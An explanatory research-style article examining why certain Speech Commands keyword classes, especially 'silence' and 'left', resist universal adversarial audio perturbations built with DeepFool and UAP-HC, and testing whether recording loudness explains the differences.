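# Why some keyword classes are more vulnerable than others to universal adversarial audio perturbations

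## Spoken keyword recognition and input-agnostic perturbations

A universal adversarial audio perturbation is one fixed, quiet sound that, when added to recordings, makes a speech classifier mislabel many of them. It is also called an input-agnostic perturbation because the attacker computes it in advance, without knowing what a speaker will say. On a widely used benchmark of spoken commands, these perturbations change the classifier's label for some words far more often than for others, for reasons that are only partly clear.

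The benchmark comes from keyword spotting, the recognition of single words from a short list. Warden (2018) explains in *Speech Commands* that most voice assistants run a small model on the phone or speaker, which checks the microphone input for a trigger such as "Hey Google". The device sends audio to a server for full speech recognition only after a likely match. The small model has to work within the limits of the device's processor and battery, and most of its input is silence, noise or unrelated talk. The model outputs a single label instead of a sentence, so researchers can count its errors separately for each keyword.

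### The Speech Commands dataset

Warden, an engineer at Google, released the Speech Commands dataset so that people outside large companies could train and compare keyword models on the same data. Version 1, from August 2017, has 64,727 recordings of 30 English words by 1,881 speakers. Version 2, from April 2018, has 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Each recording lasts at most one second and is sampled at 16 kHz, so a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers.

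Most speakers were volunteers who recorded themselves through a web page, using the microphone of their own phone or laptop. The page showed each random word for 1.5 seconds while it recorded, and a full session produced 135 recordings in about six minutes. Warden wanted cheap microphones and ordinary background noise because a real product would encounter both, and asked only that people sit alone in a room with the door closed. Software then removed nearly empty files and recordings whose mean absolute sample value was below 0.004, where the maximum possible value is 1. It kept the loudest one-second stretch of each remaining recording. Finally, a paid worker typed the word they heard, and Warden removed any clip where the answer did not match the label. The clips still differ in loudness because these steps set only a minimum volume for the speech.

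The usual task on this dataset has twelve keyword classes. Ten are command words: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". The other two are "unknown", for any other word, and "silence", for clips without speech. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 4,890 clips in the standard test set. The classes are almost equal in size, ranging from 396 clips each for "right" and "on" to 425 for "up", according to Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

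The "unknown" and "silence" classes are built differently from the ten commands, which matters for any comparison between classes. *Honk* (Tang and Lin, 2017) describes "unknown" as a single group of the 20 words in version 1 that are not commands. In version 2 the group has 25 words, including the digits from zero to nine, names such as "Marvin" and "Sheila", and words like "tree", which Warden picked because they sound similar to target words. Two clips labeled "unknown" may therefore have no speech sound in common.

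"Silence" is a slightly misleading name, because the clips contain background noise. Warden supplied several noise recordings, each about a minute long. Some were recorded near running water or machinery, and others were generated by computer. Developers make training examples by cutting one-second pieces from these files at random positions, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SpeechCommands* includes a short function for this. In the test set, the pieces are already cut. So the roughly 400 "silence" test clips come from a handful of long recordings, while the 400 or so clips of a word like "stop" come from many different speakers and rooms.

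### From waveform to label

Much of the evidence on differences between keyword classes concerns one small neural network, called Target Model A (Model A for short). Vadillo and Santana (2019) trained it on version 2 of the dataset for *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* and used it again in later work, including the 2020 study with Lozano. Model A labels 85.5% of the test clips correctly, a little below the 88.2% that Warden reports for the default network supplied with the dataset, so it is a fairly ordinary example of its type.

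A one-second clip of someone saying "go" enters the classifier as a waveform of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1. The first step cuts the waveform into 99 overlapping frames of 20 milliseconds (320 samples), each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly each frequency is present in each frame. It returns 512 components, but for a real-valued signal the second half mirrors the first, so only 257 carry information. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of 99 time steps by 257 frequencies.

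The second step shrinks each row of the grid to 40 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. It groups the frequencies into bands that get wider at higher pitches, roughly as human hearing does. It then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band and applies a cosine transform, which separates the broad shape of the spectrum from its fine detail. Because of the logarithm, adding a fixed amount of energy changes a quiet band more than a loud one. The clip is now a 99-by-40 matrix of 3,960 numbers, about a quarter as many as the waveform had.

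The network then processes the matrix much like an image. A convolutional layer slides small filters over it, and each filter gives a high output wherever its pattern occurs. In the full TensorFlow model that Tang and Lin reimplemented, the first layer has 64 filters, each covering 20 frames (about a fifth of a second of sound) by 8 coefficients. The second layer has 64 filters of 10 by 4. Model A has the same general layout, with two convolutional layers, each followed by a function that sets negative outputs to zero, and then a fully connected layer that combines everything into twelve scores, one for each class. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the label.

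A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal. If a clip is close to a boundary, a small change in the right direction is enough to change its label. An attacker with full access to the network can calculate that direction because every step from waveform to scores is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each of the 16,000 samples affects each score. Vadillo and colleagues optimised their perturbations in this way, directly on the waveform. Each perturbation is therefore also a sound of 16,000 samples, which the attacker adds to the clip sample by sample.

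### Individual and universal perturbations

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. If a classifier f labels a clip x correctly, then adding a perturbation v produces an adversarial example when f(x + v) differs from f(x) and the distortion stays below an agreed limit. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so that f(x + v) = t, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The class-by-class results for Model A come from untargeted perturbations.

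An individual perturbation works on the one clip it was made for, which is a serious limitation for live speech. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, point out that the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem for every recording, which is too slow to do while somebody is talking. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker adds the same v to every clip, but the noise is more audible. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, found their individual perturbations undoubtedly imperceptible and report that universal ones needed higher distortion.

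Universal perturbations first appeared in image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single v that meets two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, meaning that the size of the perturbation stays under a cap ξ;
- P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, meaning that the label changes for at least a share 1 − δ of natural inputs.

Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would move the image across its nearest decision boundary, then scales the total back to the cap if necessary. On six image networks, under one of the two caps they tried, these perturbations changed the label of between 78% and 94% of images not used in the search.

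Universal attacks on audio followed in 2019, when Neekhara and colleagues attacked a system that transcribes whole sentences. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) presented targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers of environmental sounds and speech. The same year, Vadillo and Santana adapted the image algorithm to spoken commands, changing it to keep a new addition to the perturbation v only if the share of fooled training clips increases.

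Vadillo and Santana also proposed a distinction that the earlier work lacked, based on how many classes a perturbation is supposed to cover:

- Level 1, single-class universal: the perturbation should work on any clip of one class, for example any "left".
- Level 2, multiple-class universal: it should work on any clip from a chosen subset of classes, for example "no" and "go".
- Level 3, fully universal: it should work on any clip whatever its class.

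The meaning of "more vulnerable" depends on the level. At Level 3, all twelve classes get the same sound, so a gap between two classes shows how unequally that sound affects them. At Level 1, each class gets a sound that the algorithm built against it, so a low figure means the search found no effective sound for that class within the cap. An effective sound may still exist, because the algorithm takes small greedy steps and can miss better solutions.

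### Measuring size and success

For the size of the perturbation, the studies of Model A use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared sample values:

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v₁₆₀₀₀²)

The cap on the perturbation's norm is 0.1. If the perturbation spreads evenly over the whole second, each sample can have a magnitude of about 0.0008. Warden's cut-off for speech too quiet to understand was a mean of 0.004, five times as much. But the norm doesn't depend on how the sound is distributed in time, so a single click of height 0.1 followed by silence also reaches the cap. The cap is also the same whether the attacker adds the sound to a loud clip or a faint one, so researchers also report decibel measures that compare the perturbation with the clip.

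The fooling rate measures an attack's success. It is the share of correctly classified clips whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. Suppose a class has 400 test clips and the classifier labels 300 of them correctly. If the perturbation changes the label of 240 of those 300, the fooling rate is 240/300, or 80%. The other 100 clips do not count, even if their labels also change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a looser definition that counts every input. If 70 of the 100 misclassified clips also changed label, the fooling rate under that definition would be 310/400, or 77.5%.

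Under the stricter definition, the rate for each class is calculated from a different number of clips. Vadillo and colleagues report that Model A recognises 66.4% of "unknown" clips and 99.5% of "silence" clips. That leaves about 271 clips for calculating the "unknown" rate and 406 for the "silence" rate. A rate of 80% on 300 clips has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between two words may well be due to chance, but a gap of thirty points is far too large to be.

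### Unequal effects across classes

Gaps that large do occur. In the Level 1 tests on Model A, fooling rates range from about a fifth of "silence" clips to about four-fifths of "go" clips. Image classifiers show a similar spread. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) fooled the image network VGG-16 on 46% of images on average, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) mentions a defence based on the same observation, which trains a network against a separate perturbation for each class and makes its robustness more even across classes.

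A fully universal perturbation adds the same sound to every clip, so if it changes the label of some words much more often than others, the difference has to come from the clips themselves or from how the network separates the classes. Vadillo and Santana suggest that the nature of the "silence" recordings makes it hard to fool the model with a small amount of noise, which is plausible because that class already consists of noise. This does not explain why Model A's predictions are much easier to change for "go" than for "left", since both are short spoken words recorded through the same web page, mostly by the same kind of volunteer.

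## How often each keyword class was fooled

Most of the class-by-class figures for Model A come from a study Vadillo and Santana posted in November 2019 and last revised in February 2021. They ran the same perturbation search against each of the twelve classes alone, six pairs of classes, and all twelve together. The search algorithm, UAP-HC, runs another algorithm, DeepFool, on one clip at a time and combines the results into a single sound.

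### DeepFool: the smallest change to one clip

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, presented a fast way to estimate the smallest change that moves an input across its nearest decision boundary. For a classifier with two classes and a straight boundary, the answer is exact. If the classifier computes f(x) = wᵀx + b and the label depends only on the sign of f(x), the shortest route to the boundary runs at right angles to it:

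r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A keyword classifier has twelve classes, so each clip has eleven rival classes and eleven possible boundaries to cross. For a clip x with label t, DeepFool calculates two quantities for each rival class j, using the network's scores before the softmax:

- the margin, mⱼ = fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x), which is how far the score for the current label exceeds the rival's score;
- the gradient difference, gⱼ = ∇fⱼ(x) − ∇fₜ(x), which is the direction of change in the waveform that closes this margin fastest.

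The estimated distance to the boundary with class j is mⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖₂. DeepFool picks the rival class with the shortest estimated distance and moves the clip toward that boundary.

The nearest class in this sense may not have the second-highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clip of "go" has a margin of 1 over "no" and 2 over "left". If the gradient difference has a norm of 10 for "no" and 40 for "left", the distances are 0.1 and 0.05. DeepFool moves the clip towards "left" because a smaller change to the waveform closes that margin.

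In a real network the boundaries are curved, so a step calculated for straight boundaries may stop short. DeepFool therefore calculates and takes a new step from each point it reaches until the label changes. Vadillo and Santana allowed up to 100 steps per clip and made each step 10% longer than the estimate, so that the clip would end up past the boundary rather than exactly on it.

DeepFool is a greedy method, so it may not find the smallest perturbation that changes a label. But in tests on images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those of the single-step fast gradient sign method. With the settings for Model A, perturbations made for individual clips changed the label of 99.9% of the clips in a preliminary test. Vadillo and Santana do not break this figure down by class, but if the test covered all twelve classes,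 it is unlikely that any class generally resists attacks made for its individual clips. The large differences between classes would then arise only when one perturbation has to work on many clips.

### UAP-HC: one sound for many clips

UAP-HC builds the universal perturbation v from these individual changes. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the training clips one at a time:

1. It adds the current v to a clip x and checks the label. If the label has already changed, it moves on to the next clip.
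2. If the label has not changed, DeepFool calculates the smallest further change, Δv, that moves x + v across its nearest boundary.
3. UAP-HC adds Δv to v. If the L2 norm of the sum exceeds 0.1, it multiplies the whole sum by 0.1 / ‖v + Δv‖₂, which brings the norm back to exactly 0.1.
4. It adds this candidate to every training clip and calculates the fooling rate. It keeps the candidate only if the rate is higher than before, and otherwise goes back to the previous v.

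HC stands for hill climbing, which refers to the fourth step. Vadillo and Santana added this check because the fooling rate became highly unstable on speech commands when they kept every change, as the original image algorithm does.

One likely cause is the rescaling in the third step. Suppose v is at the cap of 0.1, and Δv has a norm of 0.03 and is at right angles to v. Their sum has a norm of about 0.104, so rescaling it to the cap shrinks the old part of the perturbation by about 4%. Some clips that were just past a boundary may then return to their original label, and the algorithm can lose more clips than it gains. Neekhara et al. and Abdoli et al. did not need the extra check in their audio attacks, so the problem may be specific to this task.

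UAP-HC's check uses only the total number of fooled clips, which matters for any comparison between classes. Suppose a training set is half "yes" and half "left". A sound that fools 70% of the "yes" clips and none of the "left" clips has a total rate of 35%, the same as a sound that fools 35% of each. If a candidate fools ten more "left" clips but eleven fewer "yes" clips, UAP-HC rejects it, even if accepting it would have led to a better solution later. The search can therefore settle on a sound that has no effect on one of the classes.

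The result also depends on which clips the search uses and in what order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on images five times, shuffling the data differently each time, and got five quite different perturbations. The normalised inner product between any two was at most 0.1, where identical perturbations would give 1.

### Settings and clip counts

For each attack, Vadillo and Santana ran five trials, each with a different random set of clips from Model A's training data. Each trial made up to five passes through its clips, stopping early if the fooling rate reached 90%. The highest rate on any training set was 87.8%, so every single-class trial made all five passes. With 1,000 training clips, one trial may need up to five million classifications, because each candidate perturbation must be tested on the whole set.

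The size of the training set differed between attacks:

- Vadillo and Santana used 1,000 clips for each single-class perturbation.
- For pairs, they used 500 clips from each class.
- For the fully universal perturbation, the training results are all whole percentages and fit a set of 100 clips per class, which is also the number that Vadillo and colleagues used in their later experiments.

The published figures are for whichever of the five trials had the highest fooling rate on its own training clips. Vadillo and Santana measured that trial's perturbation on the standard test set, which neither the network nor the search had used, so the test clips did not influence which trial they chose. Taking the best of five still favours classes for which the trials varied a lot, and "on" in particular ranks lower when the five trials are averaged.

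Vadillo and colleagues list the number of test clips and the clean accuracy for each class, which makes it easy to convert the percentages into numbers of clips. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack on the same task, lists the same clip counts for the twelve classes. Model A labels 4,182 of the 4,890 test clips correctly.

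### Single classes

In the single-class attacks, each row of the table below refers to a different perturbation, which UAP-HC built against that class alone.

| Class | Correctly classified test clips | Fooled clips | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 302 | 253 | 83.8% |
| go | 311 | 249 | 80.1% |
| on | 345 | 261 | 75.7% |
| up | 391 | 295 | 75.5% |
| yes | 394 | 293 | 74.4% |
| off | 328 | 241 | 73.5% |
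| unknown | 271 | 198 | 73.1% |
| down | 328 | 215 | 65.5% |
| right | 351 | 224 | 63.8% |
| stop | 385 | 238 | 61.8% |
| left | 370 | 184 | 49.7% |
| silence | 406 | 79 | 19.5% |

Some differences in rank between neighbouring classes mean very little. "No" and "go" are less than four points apart, and the five classes from "on" to "unknown" are within three points of each other. But the 12-point gap between "stop" and "left" is more than three times its standard error, and "left" and "silence" are 30 points apart. These standard errors reflect only the limited number of test clips. Chance in the search for a perturbation adds further uncertainty, which is harder to estimate from a single published trial.

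The perturbation for "left" fooled 52.3% of its own training clips, and the one for "silence" fooled 23.8%. Since the search had little success even on these clips, poor generalisation to new recordings does not explain the low rates for the two classes. The drop from training to test clips is larger for some of the most vulnerable classes, at about eight points for "go" (from 87.8%) and nine for "up" (from 84.2%).

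Variety within a class evidently does not protect it from a universal perturbation, at least on this network. "Unknown" contains 25 different words, yet a single perturbation fools 73.1% of its clips, which Vadillo and Santana call considerably high for such a diverse class. "Silence" is by far the hardest class to fool, even though its clips come from only a handful of long noise recordings.

### Pairs of classes

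For each pair of classes, UAP-HC had to find one sound that works on both. Vadillo and Santana tested six of the 66 possible pairs, which they chose to vary in how similar the words sound and how often clips move from one class to the other.

| Pair | Both classes together | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, go | 68.4% | 72.5% | 64.3% |
| no, up | 66.0% | 70.9% | 62.2% |
| up, off | 62.0% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
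| unknown, stop | 47.4% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| yes, left | 36.8% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| silence, unknown | 35.6% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

The three most successful perturbations each target two of the words "no", "go", "up" and "off", and work fairly evenly on both. Each word's fooling rate is 11 to 16 points below its single-class rate. Having to fool a second class probably explains some of that drop, but the search also used only half as many training clips from each class, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

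The result for "yes" and "left" is far more lopsided. The rate for "yes" is only three points lower than when UAP-HC attacked it alone, while the rate for "left" falls from 49.7% to zero. The perturbation changed the label of none of the 370 test clips or 500 training clips of "left", even though DeepFool calculates a new change on every pass for each clip that still has its original label.

A sound within the cap may still be able to fool both words, because the search did not find the best available perturbation for the pair. The one UAP-HC built for the pair fools 281 of the 764 clips, or 36.8%. The single-class perturbation that Vadillo and Santana had already made for "yes" fools 293 clips of that word, so it would have fooled 38.4% of the combined clips even if it had no effect on "left".

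When the search combines "silence" with "unknown", the rate for "silence" falls only slightly, from 19.5% to 16.8%, but it was already low. That low rate is the main reason the combined rate for the pair is low. The sizes of the two classes have a smaller effect. Model A recognises 406 "silence" clips and 271 "unknown" clips, so the combined rate is 35.6% rather than 40.3%, the simple average of the two rates.

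A class's rate can also depend heavily on the class it is paired with. The rate for "unknown" drops by 9 points when the perturbation also has to fool "silence", but by more than 22 points when it also has to fool "stop". This may be because the search found so few "silence" clips it could fool that the perturbation was still fitted mostly to "unknown", whereas with "stop" the limited perturbation had to be a compromise between the two classes. The study has too few pairs to test this properly.

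### All twelve classes at once

The fully universal perturbation allows the most direct comparison between classes. Vadillo and colleagues later made ten more perturbations of this kind for Model A, with the same cap and number of passes, and published all ten rather than only the best one. The last column of the table shows each class's lowest and highest rates across these ten.

| Class | Fooled clips, 2019 perturbation | Fooling rate, 2019 perturbation | Range over ten later perturbations |
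|---|---|---|---|
| off | 225 | 68.6% | 39–67% |
| yes | 261 | 66.2% | 18–59% |
| no | 200 | 66.2% | 44–67% |
| go | 197 | 63.3% | 50–64% |
| up | 242 | 61.9% | 0–56% |
| unknown | 167 | 61.6% | 1–52% |
| on | 198 | 57.4% | 41–60% |
| right | 196 | 55.8% | 14–50% |
| down | 147 | 44.8% | 27–49% |
| stop | 167 | 43.4% | 28–39% |
| silence | 76 | 18.7% | 11–18% |
| left | 0 | 0.0% | 0–29% |

Vadillo and Santana give an overall fooling rate of 46.64% for the 2019 perturbation, which is probably a misprint for 49.64%. The class rates correspond to 2,076 fooled clips out of 4,182, or 49.64%, and they also describe the total as near 50%. Outside the "left" and "silence" classes, the perturbation fools 2,000 of 3,406 clips, or 58.7%.

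The ten later perturbations were weaker, with overall rates between 30.1% and 46.3% and a mean of 37.9%. Part of the difference may be because the 2019 figure is the best of five trials. The later set is therefore a better guide to what a typical run of UAP-HC achieves.

The fully universal perturbation of 2019, made to attack all twelve classes, fools more clips from two pairs of classes than the perturbations made for those pairs alone. It fools 65.0% of the "up" and "off" clips together, compared with 62.0% for the pair's own perturbation, and 50.9% of the "unknown" and "stop" clips, compared with 47.4%. Vadillo and Santana conclude that fully universal perturbations are not necessarily harder to make than perturbations for several classes. The search for a pair's perturbation could in principle have found the same sound as the fully universal one, and it had five times as many training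 clips from each class. Each rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve within the cap, so small differences between classes deserve little weight.

### Patterns that an explanation has to cover

Despite this noise, the classes fall into the same two groups in the single-class attacks and in the fully universal attack of 2019. The seven most vulnerable classes are "no", "go", "on", "up", "yes", "off" and "unknown", and the other five are "down", "right", "stop", "left" and "silence". The order within the top seven changes considerably. For example, "off" moves from sixth place to first, and "on" from third to seventh. A theory that predicted the exact order of these seven would therefore reflect chance as much as the network's behavior.

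The resistance of "silence" is the most stable result. The class is fooled 19.5% of the time when attacked alone, 16.8% in a pair and 18.7% when all classes are attacked together, and its rate stays between 11% and 18% for the ten later perturbations. For most other classes, the rate falls substantially when the perturbation has to fool more classes, so competition between classes explains at least some of the variation. Competition cannot explain "silence", which is just as hard to fool when UAP-HC attacks it alone. The reason must lie in the noise clips themselves or in how the network represents them. The noise clips are quieter than speech, so the perturbation is louder relative to them than to any other class and is not too faint to register.

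"Left" is different because its resistance depends on the attack. A dedicated perturbation fools half of its clips, well below the rate for the other words but far above that for "silence". Its rate is zero in the pair with "yes" and in the 2019 attack on all classes, and 4% or lower for eight of the ten later perturbations. For the other two, it rises to 13% and 29%, and a different class escapes almost entirely ("unknown" at 1% and "up" at 0%). These exceptions are hard to explain by a fixed property of "left" recordings alone. They fit better with the idea that a class escapes when the perturbation pushes other clips towards it.

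"No" and "go" have the highest single-class rates and remain vulnerable in every attack that includes them. In the 2019 attack on all classes, they rank third and fourth, within about five points of "off". Over the ten later perturbations, they have the highest average rates, at about 60% for "no" and 59% for "go". They are also the most consistent of the vulnerable words. "Go" never falls below 50% and "no" never falls below 44%, whereas "yes" drops as low as 18% and "up" as low as zero. "No" and "go" share a vowel, but that cannot be the whole reason, because "off" and "on" have a different vowel and are also fooled fairly often in all ten runs.

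## Explanation one: the loudness of the recordings

Some classes might be easier to fool simply because their recordings are quieter, but the published figures mostly contradict this explanation. The quietest class is the hardest to fool, and the ten command words are almost equally loud on average. There are still good reasons to expect loudness to have some effect. All the perturbations for Model A have the same cap on their L2 norm, and a sound of fixed size is more prominent in a quiet recording. The way the classifier calculates MFCCs also suggests an effect, and the explanation requires no assumptions about how the network tells words apart.

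### Relative loudness measured by peaks

Vadillo and Santana measure the loudness of a perturbation v relative to a clip x by comparing the highest peak of each:

relative loudness = 20 log₁₀(max |vᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

Relative loudness is in decibels (dB). At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the clip's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth as high. A perturbation that peaks at 0.003 has a relative loudness of −44 dB when the attacker adds it to a word that peaks at 0.5, but −24 dB when the attacker adds it to background noise that peaks at 0.05. The 20 dB difference comes entirely from the clips.

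The table below gives the mean relative loudness over each class's test clips, starting with the class whose own perturbation is loudest. The last column is for the fully universal perturbation of 2019.

| Class | Relative loudness, single-class perturbation | Fooling rate, single-class perturbation | Relative loudness, fully universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| silence | −27.3 dB | 19.5% | −23.9 dB |
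| left | −38.4 dB | 49.7% | −37.6 dB |
| unknown | −39.6 dB | 73.1% | −36.7 dB |
| down | −41.1 dB | 65.5% | −38.0 dB |
| yes | −41.7 dB | 74.4% | −37.6 dB |
| go | −42.6 dB | 80.1% | −38.0 dB |
| on | −42.8 dB | 75.7% | −36.4 dB |
| right | −43.5 dB | 63.8% | −37.6 dB |
| off | −43.7 dB | 73.5% | −38.3 dB |
| stop | −44.7 dB | 61.8% | −38.3 dB |
| no | −45.0 dB | 83.8% | −36.7 dB |
| up | −49.2 dB | 75.5% | −38.2 dB |

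Following earlier work on speech attacks, Vadillo and Santana set −32 dB as the highest acceptable level, which is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Only "silence" exceeds this limit on average, which they attribute to the lower volume of its clips. In their 2020 study, which averages five trials for each class, the perturbations met the limit for 48% of "silence" clips and for at least 89% of clips in every other class.

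### Why quiet clips should be easier to fool

The reason is the logarithm in the MFCC calculation. Suppose that a frequency band has power E in one frame of the clip, and that the perturbation adds power p. The log energy of the band then rises by:

10 log₁₀(1 + p/E) dB

The rise is 0.04 dB if E is 100 times p, 3 dB if E equals p, and 10.4 dB if E is a tenth of p.

The formula adds the two powers, which is correct on average when the perturbation is unrelated to the clip. A perturbation made for one clip can change a band's level more, because the attacker can align it with the clip's sound waves. When E is 100 times p, the perturbation's amplitude in that band is a tenth of the clip's. Perfect alignment then raises the band's level by 0.83 dB, and perfect opposition lowers it by 0.92 dB. A universal perturbation can't be aligned with hundreds of different recordings at once, so it probably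 relies more on the quiet parts of a clip.

Engineers who build keyword spotters have long regarded the logarithm as a weak point. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, note that it uses much of its range for low-level sound such as silence, which is probably the least informative part of the signal. It also gives different values for the same word at different volumes. They replaced the logarithm with a step that divides the energy in each band by a running average of recent energy. On difficult recordings made in a car, this lowered the share of missed keywords by about 14 percentage points at a rate of one false alarm every ten hours, even though the log-based system had the advantage of training at many volumes.

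Changing a recording's volume multiplies its waveform by a constant c. As Gao, Stein and colleagues (2020) show in *On Front-end Gain Invariant Modeling for Wake Word Spotting*, this adds the same amount, 2 log|c|, to the log energy of every band in every frame. In Model A, the cosine transform that follows puts this shift into the first MFCC of each frame and leaves the others unchanged. Still, when Gao and colleagues changed the volume of test recordings by up to 12 dB, their convolutional network for the word "Alexa" missed up to 34.3% more keywords in relative terms.

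Some systems cancel the shift. The twelve-class Speech Commands model in *SNAP-UQ* (2025) normalises the mean and variance of each clip's features to make it less sensitive to recording volume. This would not protect quiet clips from a fixed perturbation, though. If a classifier f ignores volume completely, then for any positive c:

f(cx + v) = f(x + v/c)

If a classifier normalises the volume of its input, only the perturbation's size relative to the clip matters, so halving the clip's volume is equivalent to doubling the perturbation, an increase of 6 dB. Model A's published description includes no such normalisation, so the equivalence holds only approximately at best. Still, if the loudness explanation is right, an attack with a fixed cap on the perturbation should fool a larger share of quiet clips than loud ones.

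### The quietest class is the hardest to fool

The "silence" clips are the quietest, so their perturbation is the loudest relative to the clips, at −27.3 dB, yet it fools the model on only 19.5% of them. The perturbation for "no" is almost 18 dB quieter relative to its clips and fools the model on 83.8% of them. The low volume of the "silence" clips explains why the reported distortion is so high for that class, but not why the class resists the attack.

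Across the twelve classes, the correlation between relative loudness and fooling rate is −0.85, calculated from the single-class columns of the table. Classes with louder perturbations tend to have lower fooling rates, the reverse of what the loudness explanation predicts. However, most of this correlation comes from "silence". Without that class, the correlation is −0.46, and with only eleven classes, chance could easily produce any value between about −0.60 and 0.60. Excluding "left" as well weakens the correlation to −0.15.

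The sign of the correlation also depends on which trials are used. The table covers only the best of the five trials for each class. The averages over all five, which Vadillo and Santana published in 2020, give a correlation of −0.35 with the "silence" class included and +0.80 without it. The second figure looks like strong support for the loudness explanation, because it means that louder perturbations go with higher fooling rates among the spoken classes.

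The recordings can't explain why relative loudness differs between perturbations for the same class, since the test clips are the same in every trial. For "left", the best perturbation has a relative loudness of −38.4 dB, while the average of all five is −48.1 dB, so the other four must average about −50.5 dB. For "up", the best perturbation is at −49.2 dB, below the average of −40.2 dB. The cap on the norm allows these differences, because a single click peaks 42 dB higher than an evenly spread sound with the same norm.

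The cap is also only an upper limit, and a search that gets stuck early may leave a perturbation well below 0.1. A poor search could therefore produce both a quiet perturbation and a low fooling rate. This might have happened with "left" and "on", which on average have the quietest perturbations and the lowest fooling rates of the ten words. The correlation of +0.80 would then mostly reflect how well the searches went.

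Low volume may even help to protect "silence". *Deep Learning Approaches for Understanding Simple Speech Commands* (Solovyev, Vakhrushev and colleagues, 2018) recommends sorting training files by volume and looking for a level below which every file counts as silence. If a simple volume threshold can identify some "silence" clips, a neural network may learn to use volume too. A perturbation with a peak about 4% as high as the clip's would do little to make background noise as loud as speech. Model A also tends to label random noise as "silence".

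### The ten words are almost equally loud

The loudness explanation could still be right about the spoken words if "silence" is a special case. Testing this requires knowing how loud the recordings of each word are. The single-class figures don't show this directly, because each class has a different perturbation with a different peak. But the fully universal attack uses the same perturbation for all twelve classes, so any difference in mean relative loudness must come from the clips.

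The last column of the table therefore indirectly measures how loud each class is. The eleven spoken classes are all within 1.9 dB of each other, from "on" (the quietest) to "off" (the loudest), so the peaks of "off" clips are on average about 24% higher than those of "on" clips. "Silence" is 13.7 dB quieter than the average spoken class, so its peaks are about a fifth as high.

The words probably differ this little in loudness because of how Warden collected the data. The recording page showed each of the ten command words five times per session, in random order. A volunteer with a quiet microphone who completed a session would have recorded both "go" and "left" quietly, so differences between microphones largely cancel out when loudness is averaged by word.

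Volume still varies a great deal within each class. Solovyev and colleagues found that some files in the first version of the dataset were very quiet and others contained only background noise. In the 2020 study, the mean levels of 99% of clips span a range of about 55 dB. Loudness could therefore help explain why a perturbation changes the label of one recording of "left" but not another. Sorting fooling rates by clip volume would test this directly, whereas class averages would hide any such effect.

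A range of 1.9 dB is very small for explaining the differences between words. The smallest change in volume that Gao and colleagues tested was 6 dB. "Go" and "left" clips differ by only 0.4 dB on average, or about 5% in peak height, yet the fully universal perturbation fools 63.3% of "go" clips and none of the "left" clips. The explanation also predicts the wrong order for the loudest and quietest words. "Off" has the loudest clips and the highest fooling rate, at 68.6%, while "on" has the quietest spoken clips and a rate of 57.4%. Across the eleven spoken classes, the correlation between relative loudness and fooling rate in this attack is only about +0.1.

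The same column helps interpret the single-class figures. The relative loudness of the perturbation for "up" is 11.0 dB lower than the fully universal one's on the same clips, so its peak must be 11.0 dB lower. For "left", the difference is only 0.8 dB. The perturbations' peaks therefore differ by about 10 dB among the spoken classes, while the clips differ by less than 2 dB. Most of the spread from −38.4 to −49.2 dB in the single-class results comes from the perturbations that UAP-HC happened to find.

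### Scaling the perturbations

Vadillo and Santana's 2020 study also tested directly how loudness affects the fooling rate. For each class, they took a single-class perturbation and changed its volume in two ways:

- They scaled it to a chosen L2 norm and added the same sound to every clip. Quiet clips then received a perturbation that was relatively louder.
- They scaled it separately for each clip, so that its peak was always the same number of decibels below the clip's peak. This removed the advantage or disadvantage of a quiet recording.

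The fooling rate rose with the amount of distortion under both methods, so loudness clearly affects whether a given perturbation works. The usual cap of 0.1 gives only one point on each class's curve. Even with a common upward trend, classes may need different amounts of distortion to reach the same fooling rate.

Vadillo and Santana's published averages show that differences in relative loudness don't explain why "silence" and "left" are the hardest classes to fool. The perturbation for "silence" fools 19.5% of clips at −27.3 dB, while the one for "no" fools 83.8% at −45.0 dB. Turning the "silence" perturbation down to −45.0 dB should make it fool even fewer clips, so comparing the two classes at equal relative loudness would widen the gap. The same is true of "left" and the other spoken classes, because the best perturbation for "left" is the loudest of that group and still has the lowest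 fooling rate. These comparisons assume that louder perturbations fool more clips across this range.

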